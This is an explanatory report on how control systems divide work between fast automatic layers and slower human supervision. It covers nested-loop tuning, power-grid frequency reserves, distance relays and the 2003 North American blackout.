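# Time-scale separation between automatic protection and human supervision in control design

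## Why do engineers split control into fast automatic layers and slow human ones?

In engineering, control means keeping a physical quantity, such as the level in a tank, the speed of a turbine, or the heading of an aircraft, near a chosen value despite outside disturbances. Most control works by feedback. A sensor measures the quantity, a controller compares the measurement with the target (the setpoint), and an actuator such as a valve or a motor moves to reduce the difference. *Advanced control using decomposition and simple elements* (Skogestad, 2023) includes disturbances in its definition of control because they are usually the reason control is needed.

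Engineers arrange the many control loops in a refinery or power grid in layers by speed. Fast loops at the bottom correct deviations within seconds or less, and slower loops above them choose the setpoints. People near the top supervise the automatic layers, which means they watch them and can change their settings or take over. Protection consists of automatic devices that work alongside the loops and disconnect, stop or limit equipment when a preset condition is met, without waiting for an operator. A pressure controller adjusts a valve continuously, while a protective device on the same vessel may go ten years without acting and then shut the plant down.

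A person can do a given job in such a system only if the time available is longer than the time required. The time available runs from the first usable sign of trouble to the point after which action no longer helps. The time required is how long a person or device needs to detect the trouble, decide and act, plus the time the action needs to take effect. An operator has time to investigate a reservoir that will overflow in six hours, but can't respond in time to a short circuit that will wreck a transformer in under a second.

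Engineers call this arrangement time-scale separation, a term that covers two easily confused ideas. The first is a mathematical result that lets a designer treat nested loops one at a time if each loop is much slower than the one inside it. The second is the decision to assign people to the slow layers. The mathematical result applies equally when a computer runs the slow layer, so it is not by itself a reason to assign a person to any layer.

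### Loops inside loops

*Towards a Theory of Control Architecture* (Matni, Ames and Doyle, 2024) uses the Apollo spacecraft's guidance system as its model case of layered control. Guidance plans a trajectory, navigation estimates where the vehicle is, and control drives the actuators to follow the plan. The control layer has to stabilise the vehicle against every gust, so it runs at high frequency and has time only for simple calculations. Guidance solves a much harder problem and issues commands far less often. The planned trajectory passes down and the tracking error passes back up, but otherwise neither part needs information about how the other works. Matni et al. find the same pattern in robots, power systems, the internet and bacteria. *Layered Multirate Control of Constrained Linear Systems* (Pappas, 2025) treats a slow planner above a fast tracking controller as the standard design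 and gives a computable bound on how far the controller can deviate from the plan.

Why should it be safe to design the two parts separately? Singular perturbation theory gives the usual answer. It began in fluid dynamics, with Prandtl's 1904 work on the thin layer of fluid next to a surface, and control engineers took it up in the 1960s and 1970s. Kokotovic, O'Malley and Sannuti (1975), in *Singular Perturbations and Order Reduction in Control Theory*, write the system as a pair of equations:

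dx/dt = f(x, z, u)

ε · dz/dt = g(x, z, u)

Here x stands for the slow quantities, z for the fast ones and u for the control input. The small positive number ε measures how much faster z moves than x. Setting ε to zero turns the second equation into plain algebra, 0 = g(x, z, u). The designer solves that for z and substitutes the answer into the first equation to get a smaller model containing only the slow quantities. The designer then freezes x, stretches the time scale by a factor of 1/ε and checks that z settles to the value the algebra gave. If the slow model and the fast settling are both stable, the complete system is stable for every positive ε up to some threshold ε*.

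An electric motor shows how separating fast and slow dynamics simplifies a model. In *Applications of Singular Perturbation Techniques to Control Problems*, Kokotovic (1983) treats the shaft speed as the slow variable x, the winding current as the fast variable z and the small winding inductance as the parameter ε. Setting the inductance to zero reduces the current to a simple formula in voltage and speed, leaving a single differential equation. Kokotovic acknowledges that engineers made this simplification long before anyone called it a singular perturbation. Singular perturbation theory later provided a way to tell when the simplification is valid and to correct it when it isn't.

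The theorem guarantees only that some threshold exists, and that threshold may be too small for practical use. *Sensitivity-conditioning* (2021), a paper on control design across several time scales, notes that the stability of the idealised pair does not guarantee the stability of the real system. Power electronics often has no natural gap in speed, so engineers have to create one by tuning.

### How much slower is slow enough?

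Suppose a controller holds the level in a tank by changing the inflow. The level is an integrating process, so it keeps rising as long as inflow exceeds outflow and does not come back by itself. The controller commands a rate of rise equal to k times the gap between the target level and the actual one. With k = 0.1 per second, a gap of one metre gives a commanded rate of 0.1 metres per second. Two inner loops, say a flow controller and a valve positioner, carry out this command. Each behaves as a lag of 1 second, meaning that its output covers about 63 percent of a step change in its input within the first second.

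At k = 0.1 the level climbs to its new target without overshooting and comes within 5 percent of it after about 25 seconds. The outer loop is roughly ten times slower than either lag, so the lags hardly matter. Raising k makes the response quicker, up to a point, but above about 0.15 the level overshoots. At k = 1.8 it overshoots by about 84 percent, then oscillates with a period of about 6.6 seconds, each swing only 13 percent smaller than the one before. It takes more than two minutes to settle within 5 percent of the target. At k = 2 the oscillations never die out, and above 2 they grow.

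The figure of 2 comes from following a wave around the loop. When the level oscillates with a period of 2π seconds, each 1-second lag delays the signal by an eighth of a cycle, and the integration in the tank delays it by a quarter. The total delay is half a cycle, so each correction reinforces the oscillation. Each lag also shrinks the wave by a factor of √2, while the tank leaves its size unchanged, so a gain of 2 is just enough to sustain the oscillation. In general, for two lags of T1 and T2 seconds, the limit on k is 1/T1 + 1/T2. Inner lags of 0.1 seconds each would allow a k of up to 20. Lags of 10 seconds each, which is fast for someone who must read a dial, interpret it and turn a handwheel, cut the limit to 0.2. An outer loop with a gain between these limits would be stable with fast machinery inside it but unstable with that person instead.

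Engineers use a rule of thumb to separate the layers. Skogestad defines the separation as the response time of the outer loop divided by that of the inner loop, and recommends a value between 4 and 10. He sets the minimum at 4 because a simple inner loop covers 98.2 percent of the distance to a new setpoint in four of its own time constants, so the outer loop can treat the setpoint as reached. Four is also the smallest ratio at which two simple nested loops do not oscillate against each other, and at 3 or less they start to resonate. *A Comparative Study of Distributed Feedback Optimizing Control Architectures* (2024) recommends a factor of at least 5. The course notes in NPTEL's *Cascade Control* advise tuning the inner loop first and then designing the outer loop around its behaviour.

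A separation of up to 10 makes the system more robust to sticking valves and ageing equipment. If an inner loop becomes half as fast as its designer assumed, a separation of 4 drops to 2 and the loops begin to interfere with each other, while a separation of 10 drops to a harmless 5. But every layer uses up some of the time window. With a factor of 10 at each step, if the first layer responds in 1 second, the second takes 10 seconds, the third 100, and the fourth about a quarter of an hour. Skogestad reports that academics often propose one large optimising controller in place of a stack of layers, but that essentially all large systems in practice use the stack.

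### Why the slow layers went to people

Supervisory control grew out of a communication delay that engineers could not remove. A radio signal takes about 2.6 seconds to reach the Moon and return, so an operator on Earth who tried to steer a robot arm there by continuous correction would have to move it very slowly or make it oscillate. Experiments on handling and driving through a time delay had shown this problem by 1965. *Supervisory control of remote manipulation* (Ferrell and Sheridan, 1967) took up the design of manipulators that could do complicated work on the Moon on command from Earth. In supervisory control, the operator sends goals and a controller at the far end closes the fast loop by itself. This arrangement also proved useful without any delay, because a local controller can react faster than a distant human to keep a gripper from dropping an object.

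Factories developed a similar arrangement in a different way. Nimmo (2007) recalls in *What is a supervisory system?* that process computers in the early 1970s had little memory and few outputs. They supervised by changing the setpoints of the electronic controllers already in place. In the process industry, "supervisory control" therefore often means a layer of software, and Skogestad uses the term that way. He also observes that decisions above the lowest layer are often manual. In this report, supervision always means supervision by people.

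People suit the slow layers for reasons unrelated to loop stability. They can interpret a situation that no designer foresaw, weigh one harm against another and answer for the choice, but they cannot guarantee a response time. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) addressed this problem in a 2007 guide, *Demonstrating the Feasibility and Reliability of Operator Manual Actions*, for judging whether a nuclear plant may rely on staff to operate equipment by hand during a fire. The guide defines available time much as above, as the time from the cue for an action to the adverse consequence if nobody acts. It splits the time required into diagnosis (working out that action is needed, and which) and implementation, which includes fetching tools, walking to the valve, turning it and checking that it worked.

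The NRC distinguishes feasible actions from reliable ones. A crew that succeeds in one attempt out of three has shown that the action is feasible. A reliable action is one that different crews can complete dependably, under varying conditions, within the time available. A real fire may cause delays that did not occur in the demonstration. Doors may be locked, handwheels may be stiff, smoke may force people into breathing apparatus, and the person who should turn the valve may be at the far end of the site. The NRC therefore asks for a time margin on top of the demonstrated time. In one example, a crew takes 15 minutes in the demonstration, so a margin of 100 percent means that the plant must still be safe if the crew takes 30. The NRC adds that a factor of 2 is not a universal rule. When the window is several hours, it expects a simple justification to be enough. When the window is some tens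 of minutes or less and the task is at all complicated, it doubts that a pass-or-fail analysis is enough.

Reliability analysts put the same comparison into a formula, which appears in Fire Engineering's *Human Reliability Quantification in Severe Nuclear Accidents*. The probability that a crew fails to respond in time is

P = 1 − Φ[ln(T / T½) / σ]

where T is the time window less the time needed for the physical manipulation, T½ is the crews' median response time, σ expresses how much crews differ from each other, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. When T equals the median, half the crews fail. Taking σ = 0.5 for illustration, a window of twice the median brings the failure rate down to about 8 percent, and four times the median brings it to about 0.3 percent. Half the median gives 92 percent. A person's chance of success thus shifts gradually with the time available, and the average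 response time is a poor guide to how much time to allow.

### Why protection stays simple, local and preset

Engineers use comparatively simple devices for jobs that people cannot do in time. The classic example is the protective relay, which measures current or voltage and signals a circuit breaker to open when it detects a fault. *Resetting Protection System Complexity* (Schweitzer and Whitehead, 2019) begins with a 1962 passage by A. R. van C. Warrington, who wrote that a relay may monitor a circuit for years before a fault occurs and must then respond "instantly and correctly". He ranked reliability above the sustained accuracy expected of measuring instruments.

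Protection devices need to be simple. If a device acts only once in a decade, its owners have few chances to discover a flaw through use, so they need to be able to test it exhaustively, and a short list of fixed conditions makes that possible. Local measurement avoids waiting for a message and removes the communication link from the things that can fail. Human judgment enters through preset thresholds, which engineers choose months or years before they are needed. An engineer can spend weeks on a setting that the relay will apply in a fraction of a second.

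A relay with a fixed threshold lacks context. It cannot detect whether the line it is about to disconnect is the last one feeding a city, and its settings fit the conditions the engineer imagined, though the grid may have changed since. No threshold is perfect, either. *Dependability Versus Security* (Pond, Lu and Mack, 2009) explains that relays set too sensitively disconnect healthy equipment, which causes needless outages and can endanger system stability, while relays set too cautiously miss real faults. Human supervision exists partly to deal with the consequences of both errors, if operators have time.

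### Three facts about power grids

The electricity grid is the most visible example of all these pieces working together. The voltage on an alternating-current grid completes 50 cycles a second in Europe and 60 in North America, and conventional generators spin in step with it. Grids store very little energy, so supply has to match demand at every moment. When a power station fails, the remaining machines at first make up the shortfall from their energy of motion, so they slow down and the frequency falls. When supply exceeds demand, they speed up. Frequency therefore behaves much like the level in the tank, as a running total of the imbalance, although demand eases a little as frequency drops. Because frequency is very nearly the same everywhere on a connected grid, a fast local controller can measure the balance of a whole continent at its own generator's terminals, without any communication.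 Grid operators use this signal in three layers of frequency control, which act over seconds, minutes, and tens of minutes or more.

Grid operators also plan for failure in advance through N-1 security, which means that the grid can lose any single element, such as a line, a transformer or a generator, without cascading failure. Suppose that two parallel lines can each carry 1,000 megawatts. If they carried 2,000 together and one failed, the other would take on double its limit, and its own protection would soon disconnect it too. An operator who respects N-1 therefore sends no more than 1,000 megawatts through the pair, unless the surviving line can bear a temporary overload. This leaves half the capacity unused in normal operation, but it gives people time to act after the first failure. The grid is then no longer secure against another failure, so operators must start restoring that security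 immediately.

The newest complication is inverter-based generation, meaning solar, wind and battery plants that connect through power electronics. These plants add no inertia, the stored energy of rotating machines that slows any change of frequency, unless their designers make them imitate it. An inverter also contains nested control loops, typically a fast one for current inside a slower one for voltage or power. Designers choose the speeds of these loops, whereas a heavy rotor is slow because of its mass. *A Lyapunov framework for nested dynamical systems on multiple time scales* (2019) extends the singular perturbation argument from two speeds to a chain of speeds and applies it to converter-based power systems. *DC Microgrids with Nested Nonlinear Distributed Control* (2026) uses the two-speed version to establish stability for small direct-current networks. In both, the designer has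 to ensure by calculation that the layers' speeds are far enough apart.

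## How does a power grid share frequency control between seconds, minutes and hours?

Suppose the Continental European grid is running at exactly 50 hertz (Hz) when a generator in France producing 1,500 megawatts (MW), about the output of a large nuclear reactor, suddenly disconnects. Nobody can replace that much power at once, so the grid replaces it in stages. Each stage is slower than the one before but can last longer, and people don't have to act for the first several minutes.

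### The first seconds: inertia

While the remaining machines cover the loss from their energy of motion, frequency falls at a rate given by the swing equation. In plain form it is

df/dt = f₀ · (P_gen − P_load) / (2E)

Here f₀ is the normal frequency, P_gen and P_load are the power going into and out of the grid, and E is the energy stored in all the rotating machines at normal speed. The factor of 2 appears because stored energy grows with the square of speed.

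In an illustrative grid supplying 300,000 MW, the machines store 1.5 million megawatt-seconds, or five seconds' worth of demand. Losing 1,500 MW of generation makes frequency fall at 0.025 Hz per second. A drop of 0.1 Hz releases about 6,000 megawatt-seconds, which covers the shortfall for four seconds.

Inertia slows the fall in frequency without any sensor, signal or decision. UCTE's *Load-Frequency Control and Performance* (2009), the rulebook of the association that formerly coordinated the continental European grid, sets 49.2 Hz as the lowest acceptable momentary frequency after a loss of up to 3,000 MW. With inertia alone, the example grid would reach that limit 32 seconds after losing 1,500 MW and 16 seconds after losing 3,000 MW. A control room cannot reliably diagnose the loss, choose a power station and raise its output in that time.

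### Up to 30 seconds: primary control

Primary control stops the fall. Each participating generator has a governor, a device that measures frequency on the spot and adjusts the flow of steam, water or fuel. NERC's *Balancing and Frequency Control Reference Document* (2021), from the body that sets reliability standards for the North American grid, compares it to cruise control in a car. The governor follows a rule called droop:

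ΔP / P_rated = −(1/R) · (Δf / f₀)

A generator's droop setting, typically 5 percent, determines how much its output changes when the grid frequency deviates. At 5 percent, a 1,000 MW generator on a 50 Hz grid would change its output by its full capacity for a deviation of 2.5 Hz, and by 40 MW for a deviation of 0.1 Hz. It can add those 40 MW only if it was running below its maximum, so primary reserve consists largely of capacity deliberately left unused.

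Droop never brings frequency all the way back to normal, because the governor would withdraw the extra power if the error reached zero. Governors that kept adjusting output until frequency was exactly 50 Hz would work against each other, because their sensors never agree perfectly. A governor reading 49.999 Hz would keep raising output while another reading 50.001 Hz kept lowering it, until one generator ran at full power and the other idled. Under droop, each frequency corresponds to a definite output, so thousands of generators can share the work without communicating.

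Continental Europe holds 3,000 MW of primary reserve and expects to use all of it at a deviation of 0.2 Hz. That works out at 15,000 MW per hertz, so a loss of 1,500 MW leaves a steady deviation of

1,500 / 15,000 = 0.1 Hz

and frequency settles at 49.9 Hz. The European Union's 2017 regulation on running transmission grids, published on EUR-Lex, sets the timing. For a deviation of 0.2 Hz or more, half the reserve must arrive within 15 seconds and all of it within 30. Smaller deviations call for proportionally less power on the same schedule, so the example needs 750 MW by 15 seconds and 1,500 MW by 30.

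Frequency dips below 49.9 Hz at first because governors and turbines take time to respond. With a six-second lag, the example grid's frequency falls to about 49.85 Hz after 11 seconds, then partly recovers. NERC puts the low point in the western North American grid at about 10 seconds.

The 0.1 Hz deviation is a cautious planning figure. UCTE assumed that demand falls by 1 percent for each hertz of frequency drop, because motors turn more slowly, and found that primary control delivered on average about 30 percent more than the minimum. Together, these effects reduce the example deviation to about 0.07 Hz. In a Texas event that NERC analyses, lower demand offset about 178 MW of a 759 MW loss, governors made up the other 581 MW, and frequency settled 0.118 Hz lower.

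### Up to five minutes: secondary control

At 49.9 Hz the grid is stable but vulnerable to another loss. Half the primary reserve is in use, so what remains could not cover a further loss of 3,000 MW. Some of the reserve comes from batteries, which run down. Most of the replacement power is flowing into France from other countries, over lines that operators had planned to use for something else.

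ENTSO-E's *Load Frequency Control Annual Report 2025* (2026), from the association of European grid operators, lists how much primary reserve each operator must provide. France's share was 516 MW and Spain's was 313 MW. With half of this reserve activated, and each country responding exactly in proportion to its share, France would supply 258 MW of the missing 1,500 MW and the other 1,242 MW would come across its borders.

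Secondary control returns the job to the area that lost the generator. To find that area, each operator calculates its area control error (ACE):

ACE = (P_actual − P_scheduled) + K · (f − f₀)

The first bracket is the difference between actual and scheduled exports, with imports counted as negative. K, in MW per hertz, represents the help that the area should give when frequency changes. Real values of K also allow for the response of demand and of other generators, but primary reserve alone is enough to show the method:

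- **France:** K is 516 / 0.2 = 2,580 MW per hertz. ACE is −1,242 + 2,580 × (−0.1) = −1,500 MW, exactly the lost output.
- **Spain:** K is 313 / 0.2 = 1,565 MW per hertz. Spain is exporting about 157 MW more than planned, and ACE is 157 + 1,565 × (−0.1), or about zero.

The Spanish controller therefore does nothing, and Spanish primary control keeps supporting the frequency. Without the K term, Spain would appear to have a surplus of 157 MW, and its controller would cancel its governors' support. K can never match the real response exactly. NERC cites early research that found setting K too high is better than setting it too low.

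The North American formula works the same way but also corrects for meter errors. It can call for more generation even when frequency is slightly high. In one of NERC's examples, an area imports 310 MW instead of its scheduled 300 while frequency is 60.01 Hz. Its ACE is −5 MW, so it should generate more, because its 10 MW shortfall outweighs the 5 MW by which it should be cutting generation to help lower frequency.

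The automatic system that acts on ACE is called automatic generation control. A computer in the control centre collects measurements every 4 to 10 seconds in Europe and sends new output targets to power plants. In continental Europe, it must use a proportional-integral rule:

ΔP_set = −(C · ACE + (1/T) · ∫ACE dt)

C and T are tuning constants. The integral keeps changing until ACE is zero, so the controller settles only when the error is gone. The EU regulation also requires a safeguard that stops the integral from building up too far and causing an overshoot. Plants must start to respond within 30 seconds and deliver their full automatic reserve within five minutes.

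Here is the recovery if France supplies the whole 1,500 MW this way:

| Secondary power added in France | Frequency | Primary reserve in use across the grid | French ACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 MW | 49.90 Hz | 1,500 MW | −1,500 MW |
| 750 MW | 49.95 Hz | 750 MW | −750 MW |
| 1,500 MW | 50.00 Hz | 0 MW | 0 MW |

As frequency rises, the governors automatically reduce their output, and the full 3,000 MW becomes available for the next failure.

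### Why secondary control has to wait

Secondary control has to run more slowly than primary control because ACE is accurate only after the governors have finished responding. At the low point of the example, frequency is 0.15 Hz below normal, but primary control is supplying only 1,500 MW, the same amount it will supply when frequency settles at 0.1 Hz below normal. Spain's ACE at that moment is 157 − 1,565 × 0.15, or about −78 MW, although the loss was not in Spain. Across all areas, the error adds up to 2,250 MW for a loss of 1,500 MW. Controllers that acted on it immediately would order 750 MW too much and push frequency above 50 Hz, and the governors would then start working against them.

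*Rethinking Frequency Control in Power Systems* (Kërçi, Vaca and colleagues, 2026) describes the traditional structure as having layers that differ in speed by roughly a factor of ten, which prevents unwanted interactions and oscillations. The present European deadlines for full delivery fit that description, at 30 seconds for primary control and five minutes for secondary control. A factor of ten is also the top of the range of 4 to 10 that Skogestad recommends for nested loops, although a deadline for full delivery is only a rough measure of how fast a loop responds.

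Secondary control has to take over before batteries and other providers with limited stored energy run out. Under the EU regulation, these providers must be able to deliver full primary reserve for a period between 15 and 30 minutes once frequency trouble has put the grid into its alert state.

### After several minutes: tertiary control and the first human action

Once France has used 1,500 MW of secondary reserve, that capacity can no longer correct the next disturbance or follow ordinary changes in demand. Operators replace it through tertiary control, which may mean starting a gas turbine, raising the output of a hydroelectric station or paying a factory to use less power.

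Manual reserve is the first stage of the European design that depends on a person. ENTSO-E's *FAQ from Stakeholder Workshops* distinguishes it from automatic reserve, which responds to frequency and area control error (ACE) signals. Grid operators request manual reserve, either for a scheduled start or for immediate activation, and it must reach full output within 12.5 minutes.

The time operators have to decide depends on how much energy the automatic layers hold in reserve. If secondary control covers the whole loss, operators have no urgent deadline, though the grid has less reserve until they act. If secondary control falls short, primary reserve has to fill the gap, and operators must act before it runs out. Suppose the batteries providing this reserve hold enough energy for 15 minutes at full output. After a loss of 3,000 MW they run at full output, so operators have 2.5 minutes to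 send an order that takes 12.5 minutes to carry out. After a loss of 1,500 MW the batteries run at half output and last 30 minutes, which leaves 17.5 minutes to decide. Operators can detect the loss and send an order in 2.5 minutes if they have rehearsed it, but they have hardly any time to investigate.

In North America, human action formally begins somewhat earlier, because NERC counts manual dispatch as part of secondary control. Dispatchers call generators, buy and sell power, and manage demand so that the plants under automatic control can still raise or lower their output as needed.

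### Names and activation times

European law has replaced the names primary, secondary and tertiary reserve with frequency containment reserve (FCR), automatic and manual frequency restoration reserve (aFRR and mFRR), and replacement reserve (RR). The old and new categories do not match exactly, since Kërçi and colleagues class mFRR as partly secondary and partly tertiary.

| Layer | What measures and acts | Current European product and time to full output | North American service and time frame | Is a person involved? |
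|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inertia | Rotating machines, with no measurement | No reserve product in the EU scheme above | Inertial control, 0–12 seconds | No |
| Primary | Governor at each plant | FCR: 30 seconds in continental Europe, 15 in Ireland | Frequency response, 10–60 seconds | No |
| Secondary | Control-centre computer, using ACE | aFRR: 5 minutes | Regulation, 1–10 minutes | Not in the automatic part; North American dispatchers also adjust by hand |
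| Tertiary | Operators, using forecasts and reserve levels | mFRR: 12.5 minutes; RR: time set by the operator | Imbalance service and reserves, 10 minutes to hours | Yes |

The European times for FCR, aFRR and mFRR are deadlines that providers must meet, whereas the North American times describe when each service usually operates and come from a document that creates no obligations.

The time limits for primary reserve haven't changed since at least 2009, when UCTE already used 15 and 30 seconds, but those for secondary reserve have changed a good deal. ENTSO-E (2018) found national limits ranging from 2 to 15 minutes. ACER, the EU agency for energy regulators, set a single limit of 5 minutes from 18 December 2024 in its *Implementation framework for the European platform for the exchange of balancing energy* (2025). Under the older 15-minute limit, secondary control would be slower than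 today's manual reserve.

### Could a grid do without some of the layers?

Ireland's grid already runs without automatic generation control. Governors hold frequency, and operators correct the remaining deviation by hand. Kërçi and colleagues, some of whom work for the Irish grid operator, want to remove the secondary and tertiary layers altogether. Primary control would handle imbalances from a tenth of a second to about five minutes, and a real-time energy market would handle longer ones.

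They support the proposal with simulations of the Irish grid and recordings from real grids. In Tasmania, frequency was much steadier during an hour when an undersea power link provided primary control than during an hour when it did not, although secondary control was running in both. They conclude that secondary control contributed very little by comparison. One recording was made in the small hours and the other in the morning, so the link may not explain the whole difference. Ireland and Tasmania also have small grids. A continental grid uses secondary control to work out which area caused a shortfall and to clear unplanned flows between countries, and a single-area grid has much less need of that.

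Their criticism of continental Europe's primary control is better supported. They blame the region's loose governor requirements for a long decline in frequency quality. In 2023, frequency was more than 0.05 Hz from normal for 15,389 minutes, above the annual target of 15,000. ENTSO-E reports an improvement to 13,922 minutes for 2025, a little under 3 percent of the year.

### What operators do before anything fails

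Most of the human work in frequency control takes place before a generator disconnects. At least once a year, European operators decide how much primary reserve the continent needs. The fixed requirement of 3,000 MW corresponds to the loss of two nuclear units, as the energy regulators' agency explained at a meeting recorded in ENTSO-E's *35rd SO ESC Minutes*. A document from Luxembourg's regulator, ILR (2025), describes a move from that fixed amount towards a probabilistic calculation. At the meeting, the agency took the position that the new method may raise the requirement but not lower it. Under the EU regulation, the aim is for the reserve to fall short no more than once in 20 years.

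Operators divide the total reserve among themselves according to how much electricity each area generates and consumes. They pay power plants, batteries and large consumers to stand ready. ENTSO-E's *Frequency Containment Reserves (FCR)* describes a market in which twelve operators from nine countries buy this reserve together. Each provider must show in advance that its equipment meets the requirements, and operators reassess it at least every five years. No single unit may hold more than 5 percent of the continental reserve, up from 3 percent in 2009, so that one failure cannot remove both a large supply and much of the reserve that covers its loss.

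To size secondary and manual reserve, operators study at least a full year of past imbalances. They must hold enough to cover the largest single loss in their area and, together with any replacement reserve, to cover the area's imbalances 99 percent of the time.

Plants offer aFRR for 15-minute periods, and offers close 25 minutes before each period starts. Operators have until 10 minutes before the start to pass the offers to the shared European platform, and they can withdraw an offer if using it would overload a line. From then on, a computer chooses among the offers, and according to ENTSO-E's *PICASSO IGCC Stakeholder Workshop* (2023) it makes a new selection every four seconds.

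## How can a relay act in milliseconds and still leave operators time to act?

Inertia and reserves absorb the loss of a power station, so operators have several minutes to respond. A short circuit, or fault, on a transmission line leaves far less time. When a line touches a tree or lightning strikes it, current flows to the ground and rises far above its normal value, while the voltage nearby collapses. Generators close to the fault can no longer deliver all their power, so they speed up and may fall out of step with the rest of the grid. A relay and its circuit breakers have to disconnect the line within about a tenth of a second, before anyone in a control room could notice.

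An overload is much less urgent than a fault. A line carrying 120 percent of its rated current still works, but its conductors slowly warm up, stretch and sag. Heating rises with the square of the current, so 1.5 times the rated current produces 2.25 times as much heat as the rated current, while a fault current of ten times the rating produces 100 times as much. An operator often has time to relieve an overload by changing the output of power stations or disconnecting customers. A relay that mistakes an overload for a fault disconnects the line before the operator can act.

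### How a relay locates a fault

The most common relay on transmission lines is the distance relay, also called an impedance relay. It measures voltage and current at one end of the line and divides one by the other:

Z = V / I

The result is the impedance, in ohms. During a short circuit, it depends mainly on the length of line between the relay and the fault. On a line with an impedance of 60 ohms, a reading of 30 ohms means the fault is halfway along.

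NERC's *Increase Line Loadability by Enabling Load Encroachment Functions of Digital Relays* (2005) describes two 60-ohm lines in a row, one from substation A to B and one from B to C. The relay at A protects line A–B and can also back up the equipment protecting line B–C. It has three zones, each with its own reach and delay. In the table, the zone 3 reach comes from NERC's example, and the other two reaches and the zone 2 delay are typical values.

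| Zone | Reach from A | Delay before tripping | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 ohms, or 80 percent of line A–B | None | Faults that are certainly on line A–B |
| 2 | 75 ohms, or 125 percent of line A–B | About 0.3 seconds | Faults near B |
| 3 | 150 ohms, or both lines plus 30 ohms | 1 to 2 seconds | Backup for line B–C |

Zone 1 stops short of B because small measurement errors make it impossible to tell a fault just before the substation from one just after it.

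Suppose a fault occurs 10 ohms beyond B. The relay at B that protects line B–C measures 10 ohms, which is in its zone 1, and opens its breaker immediately. The relay at A measures 70 ohms and starts its zone 2 timer, but the fault current from A stops before the timer runs out, so the relay resets. If the breaker at B sticks, the current keeps flowing and the relay at A opens its breaker after 0.3 seconds. For a fault 50 ohms beyond B, the relay at A measures 110 ohms and waits for the longer zone 3 delay. The relay nearest the fault therefore acts first, without any message between substations.

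This kind of backup disconnects more than it needs to, because opening the breaker at A for a fault on line B–C also takes the healthy line A–B out of service. The alternative is local breaker failure protection, which starts a timer when a relay orders a breaker to open. If current is still flowing when the timer runs out, the other breakers at the same substation open. The relay at A then doesn't need to reach as far, but the owner has to install extra equipment at B.

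### Why a heavy load can look like a distant fault

A distance relay also measures impedance when there is no fault. On a 345 kV line, each conductor's voltage to ground is 345,000 / √3, or about 199,000 volts. At 1,000 amperes, the relay measures about 199 ohms, well beyond the 150-ohm reach of zone 3. If the current doubles and the voltage falls by 15 percent, the measured impedance drops to about 85 ohms.

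Whether that trips the relay depends on the angle between voltage and current. Both rise and fall in waves, and the current usually lags behind the voltage by part of a cycle, which engineers express in degrees. In a fault on a high-voltage line the lag is typically 75 degrees or more, and under ordinary load it is much smaller. A traditional distance relay therefore has its longest reach at the angle typical of faults:

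reach at angle θ = maximum reach × cos(θ_max − θ)

The relay's reach varies with the impedance angle and forms a circle when plotted, which engineers call a mho characteristic. With a maximum reach of 150 ohms at 85 degrees, the relay at A reaches only 86 ohms at 30 degrees. An 85-ohm load at that angle is still within reach and can trip the relay, although no fault exists.

An overload raises the current, lowers the voltage and increases the lag, all of which move the reading towards the tripping zone. The lag grows because a heavily loaded line consumes more reactive power, which sustains electric and magnetic fields without doing useful work. The zone 3 delay does not help, since an overload lasts much longer than two seconds.

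### The blackout of 14 August 2003

Between 15:05 and 15:41 that afternoon, northeastern Ohio lost three 345 kV lines after they touched trees that their owner, FirstEnergy, had not cut back far enough. The lines were carrying less than their rated current. The company's alarm system had failed, so its operators had limited knowledge of what was happening. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout*, the official report, concluded that disconnecting 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron could have averted the blackout. FirstEnergy had no automatic scheme for this, and its operators did not try to do it by hand.

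At 16:05:57 a zone 3 relay disconnected the Sammis-Star line, the last 345 kV path from southeastern to northern Ohio. The relay operated according to its settings, although the line had no fault. The line was carrying about 120 percent of its rated current, the voltage at its Star end was around 91 percent of normal, and its reactive flow was almost ten times higher than earlier in the day.

In the next five minutes, thirteen more important lines tripped in the same way. Some zone 2 relays in Michigan reached more than 200 percent beyond their own lines and had no deliberate delay. By 16:13 more than 508 generating units at 265 power plants had shut down, and tens of millions of people had no electricity.

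The equipment would have allowed operators much more time than the relays did. One 138 kV line in Ohio carried 160 to 180 percent of its normal rating for 20 minutes before it tripped. Zone 2 and zone 3 relays disconnected lines within a second or two, but the Task Force estimated that each of those lines might have lasted up to 20 or 30 minutes before sagging into something. It also judged that the grid would probably have stayed stable after each such loss, at least until the lines across Michigan failed at 16:10:38.

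The Task Force considered it possible that operators would have used those minutes, but FirstEnergy's operators had already missed chances for an hour, and more time alone would not have repaired their alarms. The investigators blamed the relays for the speed and spread of the cascade, not for starting it. They also wrote that the relays acted too fast for operators or automatic equipment to do anything useful after 16:05:57. Their own modelling casts doubt on this claim for automatic equipment, because it indicated that automatic load shedding triggered by low voltage, had Ohio installed it, might have acted by 16:09:06 and prevented later overloads. The claim is more convincing for operators, because three minutes is very little time to understand a failing grid and decide whom to disconnect.

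### The rule that reserves time for operators

NERC first recommended that utilities check their zone 3 relays on lines of 230 kV and above and correct the unsuitable ones by the end of 2005. NERC's *Beyond Zone 3 EHV Report* covers a second review, which extended the work to other relays that respond to load. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees electric reliability in the United States, approved the permanent rule, NERC standard PRC-023, in its order *Transmission Relay Loadability Reliability Standard* (2010).

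The rule requires relays to detect all faults without limiting the load a line can carry or interfering with operators. NERC's *Determination of Practical Transmission Relaying Loadability Settings V1.1* (2024), the guidance for the rule's current version, explains that operators must keep their "ability to consciously take remedial action" during short overloads. The blackout investigators thought operators should have 15 minutes for emergency measures after an extreme event, and the rule uses that time to set a limit on current.

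An owner can choose among several criteria for each line. The most general one requires that a relay not trip at or below 150 percent of the line's highest seasonal rating for a loading period of about four hours. If the owner has calculated a 15-minute rating, another criterion sets the limit at 115 percent of that rating. The 150 percent figure is meant to approximate the 15-minute rating plus a margin, and the two limits are equal for a line that can carry about 130 percent of its four-hour rating for 15 minutes. In both cases, engineers test the setting at 0.85 of normal voltage, with the current lagging the voltage by 30 degrees.

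For a 345 kV line with a four-hour rating of 1,000 A, the 150 percent criterion gives

Z = (0.85 × 345,000) / (√3 × 1.5 × 1,000) ≈ 113 ohms

The relay's reach at 30 degrees must be less than this limit. The zone 3 setting from the earlier example meets the requirement, with a reach of 86 ohms at that angle. If the owner has calculated a 15-minute rating of 1,200 A for the line, the limit rises to about 123 ohms, which allows a longer reach for backup.

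NERC's example line has an emergency rating of 2,000 A, which lowers the limit to about 56 ohms. The same zone 3 setting now fails by a wide margin. At 0.85 of normal voltage and a 30-degree lag, it would trip at about 1,970 A, slightly below the current the line's owner allows in an emergency.

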